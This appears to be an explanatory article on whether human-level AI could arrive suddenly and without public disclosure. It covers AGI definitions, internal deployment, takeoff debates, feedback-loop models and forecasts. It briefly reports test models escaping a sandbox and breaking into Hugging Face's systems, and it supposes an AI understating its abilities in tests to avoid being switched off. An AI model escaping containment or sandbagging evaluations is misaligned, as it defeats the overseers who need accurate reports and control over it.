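# How likely is a sudden, unannounced arrival of human-level AI under current release and oversight practices?

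## What "sudden", "unannounced" and "human-level" mean here

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is software at least as good as skilled people at essentially all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. They work largely in private, training, testing and using a new model internally for some time before any customer can try it. In September 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes AGI is here, though many researchers disagree.

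Whether human-level AI could arrive suddenly and without the public knowing depends partly on how companies train, test and release models. It also depends on what the terms mean, because people who argue about it often have different events in mind.

### Whose level, and at what

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do many jobs. Because the definition is based on paid work, proof that a system meets it would come only after employers have tried it on real jobs.

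Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, uses a much stricter definition. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines AGI as a system that is "at least as good as the best human X'ers" for every cognitive task, skill or job X. A system could meet OpenAI's definition well before it met this one.

Another approach borrows from intelligence testing instead of looking at jobs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and divide that person's abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Hendrycks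 and colleagues state that the score does not forecast automation, so a system could in principle take over a lot of paid work while scoring below 100%.

The choice matters for secrecy. If the bar is "most" paid work, systems close to it are probably on sale already, and the public has some idea of what is coming. If the bar is the best human at everything, AI will reach it later, when it may be doing much of the research inside companies that may have more reason to keep quiet. Matching skilled people, but not the best ones, across essentially all cognitive work is a bar between the two.

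### Why the threshold may pass without agreement

All of these definitions are harder to apply because AI abilities don't rise together. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI figures in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system like this is far better than skilled people at some work and worse at other work, so when it becomes "human-level" depends on which of the remaining gaps one thinks are important.

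Averaging the abilities makes this worse. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean in Hendrycks and colleagues' score lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, forming new memories, would score 90%, yet a person with that profile could not hold down most jobs.

Comparing each ability separately with a human sample still requires a judgment call about how high to set the bar. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a system that beats the sample's median on all of the paper's ten cognitive faculties, then mentions a stronger test, matching the sample's best score on every faculty. A system that passed only the first test would be much less capable than one that passed both.

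Even on a single test, the result can depend on the setup. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

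More evidence of this sort may not end the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems already are AGI against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was indeterminate for lack of data on whether AI was replacing labour. Because the families measure different things, a better model can either widen or narrow the disagreement.

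Under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and its verdict would have changed how the two companies shared revenue and research. In April 2026 they replaced that trigger with fixed dates, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu describes in *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026). Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

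An arrival is "unannounced" if people outside the company don't know what its best system can do. The term can't just mean that nobody has claimed to have human-level AI, because Brockman has already made that claim and it didn't settle whether human-level AI has arrived.

### From training run to public release

A large model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text (and often images or other data) from an enormous collection. Developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining takes a great deal of hardware. Astra's training run, OpenAI's largest up to then, used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders can see a data centre of that size being built, at least in satellite images, but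 not what is running in it or how well the run is going.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, which is a large part of why models have improved so fast at mathematics and programming. Outsiders learn almost nothing at this stage unless something leaks.

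Then the company's own staff start using the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, above all for AI research, and some may never be released. Companies say little about this stage, though they sometimes publish what an internal model has produced. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which outside mathematicians had yet to confirm. As the AGI Society notes, the solution came from an internal model that OpenAI described in the announcement as more capable than Astra, its newest product.

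Testing for dangerous abilities overlaps with internal use and gives outsiders, including evaluators under contract, their first organised look at a model. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report, along with other unpublished data. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. That conclusion became public on November 5, almost four months after July 15. Governments may also see models before release, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that the American review is voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check.

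The public also learns about models through accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without the break-in, OpenAI would have had little reason to tell the public about those tests.

The next stage is limited release. Fried recounts that OpenAI had already slowed the process for Astra to add safety tests, after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its safety policy. It then gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised general release to paying customers "in the coming days". It kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. At general release, independent researchers can finally run whatever tests they like, but only on the version the company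 chose to sell.

### Three different events

"Sudden and unannounced" can describe at least three things.

A *single-step jump* happens when one training run or new method takes a developer's AI from clearly below human level to human level, surprising the developer's own staff. In an *undisclosed arrival*, human-level AI exists inside a company for months before the public learns of it, though some officials, rivals or employees may know. In a *fully hidden arrival*, governments, rivals and the press all fail to detect the AI.

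Evidence against one of these is often not evidence against the others. If public test scores rise steadily for years, that counts against a single-step jump but not against an undisclosed arrival, because a company can keep improving its models steadily and stop reporting results for the last stretch. A developer could also leap to human level overnight and publish the results the next morning, which would be sudden but not secret.

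Kokotajlo's scenario shows how easily the two kinds of secrecy get mixed up. He expects that only a few teams, the company's leadership and security staff, and selected people in the White House would know, though he also expects the Chinese government to find out by spying. This is an undisclosed arrival but, by his own account, not a fully hidden one. A critic who replies that foreign intelligence services would discover the secret therefore does not contradict him.

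There is one firm logical relation here. If human-level AI stays fully hidden for months, it is also undisclosed for those months, so a lasting fully hidden arrival can't be more probable than an undisclosed one. No such ordering ties either of them to a single-step jump. (A jump would probably make silence easier, though, since outsiders would have had less warning that there was anything to look for.)

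### Smooth inside, sudden outside

Progress can also seem gradual to a developer's staff and abrupt to everyone else. The size of this difference depends on how fast capability grows and on the disclosure lag, the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and the public learning of it. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the lag is *L* months, the best internal system is ahead of the best one the public knows about by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) on that measure.

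The following illustration uses round numbers and does not measure any company. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's original chart had this horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. The illustration uses Kokotajlo's guess of roughly three to nine months for the lag.

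| Disclosure lag | Hidden factor if horizons double every 4 months | Hidden factor if they double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 |

If the best publicly known model can do tasks that take a person eight hours, then at the slower pace the company's internal model can do tasks of between 13 and 38 hours, the longest of which is about a working week. At the faster pace with a nine-month lag, it can do tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work. The company's staff saw no jump in either case. Halving the doubling time or doubling the lag squares the ratio between the internal and public models' task lengths, so a delay that was harmless when progress was slow can matter a great deal once progress speeds up.

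If the lag and the pace of progress both stay constant, the public sees the same smooth curve as the staff, only later. The public sees a jump when the gap closes all at once, which can happen when a company releases its current best model after a long silence, an employee leaks the model's test results, or an incident exposes it. Long intervals between releases have a similar effect, because several doublings then become public on the same day.

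In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize described as a "step-function change". Outsiders can't tell from the public scores whether capability jumped suddenly or rose gradually through internal versions that nobody outside OpenAI tested.

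### The disagreement in brief

Those who think an abrupt arrival is unlikely point to how companies behave now. Companies test models before release, release them in stages, give some outsiders access, and can withdraw a model that goes wrong. Their employees also talk about their work, and rivals watch what they do. OpenAI has made gradual exposure a principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". On this view, by the time human-level AI exists, people will have been using slightly weaker AI for months.

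The opposing case is that these habits govern products, while the decisive work may happen before there is a product. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team if it could keep only one. A company could build such a system without releasing anything. Stix and colleagues add that competition may lead companies to release less as their systems improve. Outside access also has limits, even when a company grants it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic opened its internal data to the evaluators, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

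## Theoretical arguments and forecasts about the speed of arrival

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The term now usually means a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up.

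Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable "takeoff". Since at least 2008, they have argued about how long it would last and how much warning would come before it. Almost all of that argument is about speed, which affects secrecy indirectly because a faster takeoff leaves outsiders less time to find out.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its most detailed early form in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his version, an AI's thinking yields better algorithms or more computing power, which allow more and better thinking. The outcome depends on the returns on this "cognitive reinvestment", that is, on whether each round yields enough to make the next one bigger.

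He explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Fermi's team raised *k* by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a little at a time. After each pull but the last, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

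At that point *k* was 1.0006. Growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, had been enough on their own to make *k* 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew in advance roughly where the threshold lay because he understood uranium. Someone who had only watched the earlier readings, and expected the next pull to behave like the last few, would have been badly wrong.

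Yudkowsky says that he isn't arguing by analogy and that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. He uses *k* to sort the possible outcomes. If *k* is well below 1 for AI, each further gain requires exponentially more computing, the easy discoveries run out, and millions of brilliant AIs achieve little more than one. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, because each AI contributes only a tiny share of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Prompt *k* covers only the gains that an AI can reinvest without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. If prompt *k* is far above 1, the first AI that can sustain its own improvement improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or getting more hardware.

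The case for a jump therefore depends on each round of fast reinvestment producing gains that outweigh the effort it takes. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to require exponentially growing effort. Humans have also never been able to use what they gained from farming, science or computers to give themselves bigger or faster brains, but an AI could do the equivalent.

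This is suggestive at best, because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers improving a neural network may face a very different curve. A high *k* would also not mean a single-step jump in the strict sense, since an explosion consists of many rounds, and the developer's staff could see each one if they were looking. Even Fermi had some warning, since each plateau on his instruments was higher than the last. The equivalent in AI would be a noticeable speedup in research while people still do part of it, which insiders can observe but outsiders mostly can't.

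### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI and then safety at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which became the standard statement of the gradualist view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his reasoning. Anyone who can build an impressive thing now could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still have been useful. So a technology that changes the world should have forerunners that change it somewhat less.

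Christiano made this testable. He expects world output to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, while doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. On this view, people would have years of obvious upheaval to prepare, and human-level AI would not surprise anyone who followed the news. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

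For Christiano's argument to hold, the forerunners must be nearly as valuable as the finished system, and someone must have built and used them. Yudkowsky disputes both points. The two debated the question on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, and *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* later revisited their conversation.

Yudkowsky objects to the first point, arguing that some inventions do almost nothing until they work. The Wright brothers didn't enlarge an earlier aeroplane that flew slightly less well, and no earlier bomb came close to being an atomic bomb. His favourite example is the chimpanzee. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimp, and again from chimp to human. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

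Christiano admits that the example is awkward for his position. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could lie unused until some small change made them useful. AI companies do look for such gains, he argues, and would adopt an easy tenfold improvement as soon as they noticed it. Yudkowsky answers that a modest change to a chimp's brain still produced something that works across an enormous range of tasks. He argues that such designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that engineers may find one by accident.

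Christiano's reply explains why the human case could be a poor guide to AI, but it doesn't rule out that an intensively searched field contains large, easy improvements that researchers have overlooked. As a mild example, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that part of the recent acceleration in AI came from progress getting easier, as when reinforcement learning began to produce gains, rather than from greater effort. Thousands of well-paid researchers had not already exhausted that gain, though it didn't take anyone to human level in one step.

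The second point, that people would be using the forerunners, is an even weaker guide to what the public will notice. Governments can take years to approve something like self-driving cars, and Yudkowsky thinks AI could become overwhelmingly powerful before most people can buy such a car. An AI might also understate its abilities in tests if it expected people to switch it off for being too capable. This is one of the few possibilities in the debate that would surprise the developer's own staff, because their measurements would be wrong too.

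Even apart from this, the output test can record a fast takeoff when the technology developed gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows smoothly and rapidly from a tiny base, it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate it. Output may then go from ordinary growth to doubling within a year, with no four-year doubling in between.

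Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The article describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson, an economist of AI progress, in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A continuous takeoff could therefore still be fast enough to leave very little time for disclosure.

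### How much can past technologies settle?

Both men also appeal to history. Christiano's examples mostly show smooth progress: the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, ships and computers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has collected many technologies that improved just as steadily. Yudkowsky counters with nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, AlphaGo (the Google DeepMind program that was far better than earlier Go programs) and AlphaFold, which made a similar advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another comparison.

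Counting cases is better than trading examples, but the count depends on how researchers choose the cases. Leaps will seem common if they choose technologies remembered for a sudden breakthrough, and rare if they choose industries with long, tidy records, because those industries tend to be mature.

The size of a leap can be measured by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived all at once. By that measure, a leap worth a century of bridge-building might be historically remarkable and a leap worth one year of AI research unremarkable. But AI now advances a lot in a year. If a developer is one ordinary year away from human-level AI, a leap too small to include in a history of technology would be enough to reach it. A low historical rate of very large leaps is therefore good evidence against human-level AI appearing suddenly while the field is weak, but much poorer evidence once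 the field is close.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what is being measured. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Evolution and economic history provide little evidence about AI that does AI research. Most of the current disagreement about speed is about this feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more research labour and the extra labour produces further improvements in AI.

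A simple model shows what it takes for the loop to accelerate. Let *software quality* mean how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling software quality then requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is 1.78 when *r* is 1.2 and 2.38 when *r* is 0.8.

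Suppose AI supplies all the research labour, this labour grows in proportion to software quality, and computing power does not limit progress. After each doubling of quality, the next one needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, and twice as much labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 that ratio is 0.89, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. At *r* = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress continues but keeps slowing down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is *r* = 1, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's *k* = 1.

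The table shows this calculation for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement in software, assuming for illustration that the first takes three months.

| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74 months | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 19 months | about 1 month |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 11 days |
| 2.0 | 10 months | 4 days |

At *r* = 1.2 the process takes a year and a half, which is longer than many new models stay unreleased. For the public to experience the arrival as overnight, *r* would have to be well above 1, or the company would have to stay silent for a long time. Even at *r* = 2 the early doublings take months, so the developer's staff would have some time to see what was happening. The last few doublings would be too quick for ordinary testing.

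The model also doesn't specify where human level lies. If the AI already matches skilled people at everything when the loop starts, the explosion comes after the arrival and doesn't affect how sudden the arrival was. If the AI is excellent at AI research but mediocre at much else, the loop could bring it to human level in months. An undisclosed arrival is easier in this second case, because a company could get from a good research tool to human-level AI between two product releases.

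### The objection from scarce computing power

AI researchers learn by running experiments, which require scarce chips. A company with ten times as many researchers but no more chips would have more ideas than it could quickly test. Yudkowsky's own thought experiment, recounted in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem. He once asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. They would surely need less time, but not a million times less, because other inputs would become the limit.

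To put this into the formula, suppose that doubling research labour, with computing power fixed, raises useful research effort by a factor of 2^*a*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. The ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/*r* − *a*), and the loop accelerates only if *r* times *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.2, *a* has to exceed 0.83. If *a* were 0.7, each doubling would take about 10% longer than the last, so progress would slow down. An estimate of *r* alone therefore can't show that the loop would accelerate.

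The value of *a* may also change. Researchers can respond to a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but there may be a limit to how much compute this saves. Davidson discusses "scale-dependent" algorithms, which only begin to work when training runs are very large, so small experiments may not reveal them. If much of progress comes from such algorithms, a company with fixed hardware would miss them no matter how capable its AI was.

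### Davidson's update of November 2026

After METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, Davidson revised his views on two conclusions that people tended to conflate. He shifted strongly towards expecting AI to fully automate AI research sooner, because AI is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He shifted only moderately towards expecting progress to then keep accelerating with computing power held fixed.

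He splits the loop into stages. For capability he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks.

He has most changed his view of how much research labour a developer gains when its AI improves. Recently a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in quality-adjusted labour, and he now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. In the simple model, labour may grow more than proportionally with software quality, which would make it easier for the loop to accelerate.

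Davidson then asks how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power doesn't grow with it, which is the question of *a*. Research has already sped up by a factor of about two, and he thinks it did so without running into a shortage of chips. He takes this as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views, which he has seen some economists defend. On those views, the slower-growing input sets the pace and extra labour makes hardly any difference. The speedup is still compatible with a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which is the version he had always found most plausible. He also cites METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against the worry about scale.

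He makes a small upward revision to the last link, from total effort back to better AI, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from each unit of effort yielding more, which means a higher *r*. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress got faster has to revise at least one stage upwards, even if they doubt that AI labour was the cause, because if effort did not grow much, its yield must have.

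Davidson does not assign a value to *r* and concludes that it "still could go either way". He adds that even without sustained acceleration, fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster. That speedup may matter nearly as much for disclosure as an explosion would, because faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models even if the disclosure lag stays the same.

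### Was it labour or chips?

The weakest step in Davidson's reasoning may be his claim that research sped up with faster growth in labour but not in computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes this. He argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to *train* models as a large part of the explanation for the speed-up, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for *experiments*. He thinks faster growth in experimental computing power is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

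Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast if experimental computing power grows at twice its usual rate and nothing else changes. Tadepalli expects growth in computing power to explain about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI labour does. If so, Davidson's evidence against bottlenecks is weaker, because it comes from a period when chips increased too, and so can't show how labour performs without extra chips.

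Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what would have been sensible for Anthropic to do, without figures for what it did. Davidson's argument depends on the opposite assumption, and he gives no figures for it in his post either. Records of how Anthropic divided its hardware between experiments and other uses would settle the question, but outsiders seldom get such internal data.

Tadepalli also objects that an AI can be superhuman at AI research without being human-level at everything. This objection applies whatever is causing the acceleration. People who expect a long wait usually say that the remaining abilities need data from outside AI research, and that collecting it is slow. Evidence of faster AI research doesn't weaken that argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues instead that once a company has an AI that can take over its research, the company can use it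 to build better AIs and will quickly get one that can do all white-collar work.

The likelihood of a single-step jump depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. The remaining abilities will probably arrive one by one if they depend on slow data collection, which would give staff and customers time to notice, but they could arrive at the same time if an automated researcher can find one method that supplies them all.

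Tadepalli also observes that Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, has caught up again in publicly released models. If better internal AI gave a compounding advantage, the leaders should have widened their lead. He grants that DeepMind may still be behind internally, so the observation is weak evidence against an explosion already under way and is little help in predicting next year.

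### The AI Futures forecasts

The most explicit numerical forecasts come from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In November 2026 they also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which they define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Matching skilled people is a lower bar, so human-level AI would arrive no later than Top-Expert-Dominating AI and perhaps somewhat earlier.

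They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
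| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of Davidson's, which assumes an explosion from software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures model, keeping only trajectories with today's estimated acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree quite well, but they are less independent than the number of rows in the table suggests. Most rest on the same recent acceleration, much of it measured at one company, and Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their single biggest influence. If Tadepalli is right that chips explain much of that acceleration, several of the dates would move later together. Davidson's model assumes an explosion, so it isn't evidence that one will happen.

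The February date deserves particular caution. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. To get the new date, they discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the estimate and left the model otherwise unchanged. A model that gave such a low probability to current conditions may have the wrong structure, and discarding simulated futures does not fix that. They acknowledge this and list possible reasons for the failure, without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2 times in May, the predicted arrival moved later.

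Their forecasts have also moved a good deal within a year. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it projected that AI would speed up research less before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, METR's report brought the superhuman researcher forward to 2027.

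It is reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, but METR's report contained facts about Anthropic's internal situation that the company's staff had known for months. Forecasters who follow the subject full-time were therefore working from outdated information, and they found out because the company let evaluators in. This is a small example of the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, and it affected the outsiders best placed to work out what was happening inside.

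AI progress has also fallen short of some predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of a takeoff during 2027, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Yet by November the same group estimated that the research speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This speed-up is a different quantity from benchmark progress, and it matters more in the theory of the feedback loop.

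### What other forecasters expect

Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything. He gave this estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he did as a private citizen after joining OpenAI's board. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reason, a feedback loop in which companies automate AI development and the automation rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the labour going into it.

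This is hard to reconcile with a long and visible run-up. World output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years. If superintelligence came within a year and then made output double within another, that would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's old test. His gradualism could still be right only if the economic effects lagged years behind the technology. He told Patel there was very little chance that the world would "make that transition in a way that looks smooth".

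In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but an average date alone would hide the chance he gives to a very abrupt change much sooner.

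| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | Within a year of November 2026 | About 33% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | Under 50%, though "not so far under" |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion to AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
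| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |

These people mostly know one another's work and reacted to the same report within a few weeks, so the table is a poor substitute for a large survey. But wider groups have not done better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This record is a reason not to be very reassured by panels that predict slow progress, though 18 months is a short period, and errors that all come from one burst of acceleration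 could reverse if it fades.

None of the events in the table depends on disclosure. A superhuman researcher that Anthropic announced on the day it finished training would count the same as one it concealed for a year. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's test, which asks whether a four-year doubling of world output will precede the first one-year doubling. That question covers only speed, measured through the economy, so it would miss human-level AI that a company used only for its own research. A question that resolved when a company announced AGI could be triggered too early by a claim like Brockman's, and a company that had human-level AI might prefer to say nothing.

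Estimating the probability of an arrival that is both fast and undisclosed therefore also requires estimating how likely a company is to stay silent if things move fast, which none of these forecasters does. That second estimate may be harder to make. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Kokotajlo, and found that the technical claims mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. People can extrapolate capability trends, but whether a company tells the public depends on its rivals, its lawyers and the government of the day.

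## What published measurements show about jumps in capability

A single-step jump to human-level AI would be more plausible if lesser abilities also tended to appear all at once. In 2022, they seemed to. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored about as well as chance and large ones scored well, with little in between. They called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

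Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* More than 92% of the emergent abilities they counted in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. Such rules can make gradual improvement look sudden. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, an all-or-nothing score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden rises became gradual.

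All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump on a graph, but that score is often the one that matters in practice, because someone who needs a program to run gets nothing from one that is nearly correct. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models can therefore get steadily better at predicting text for years while some useful skill stays at chance level, and that skill can then improve rapidly.

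### A change of pace in 2024

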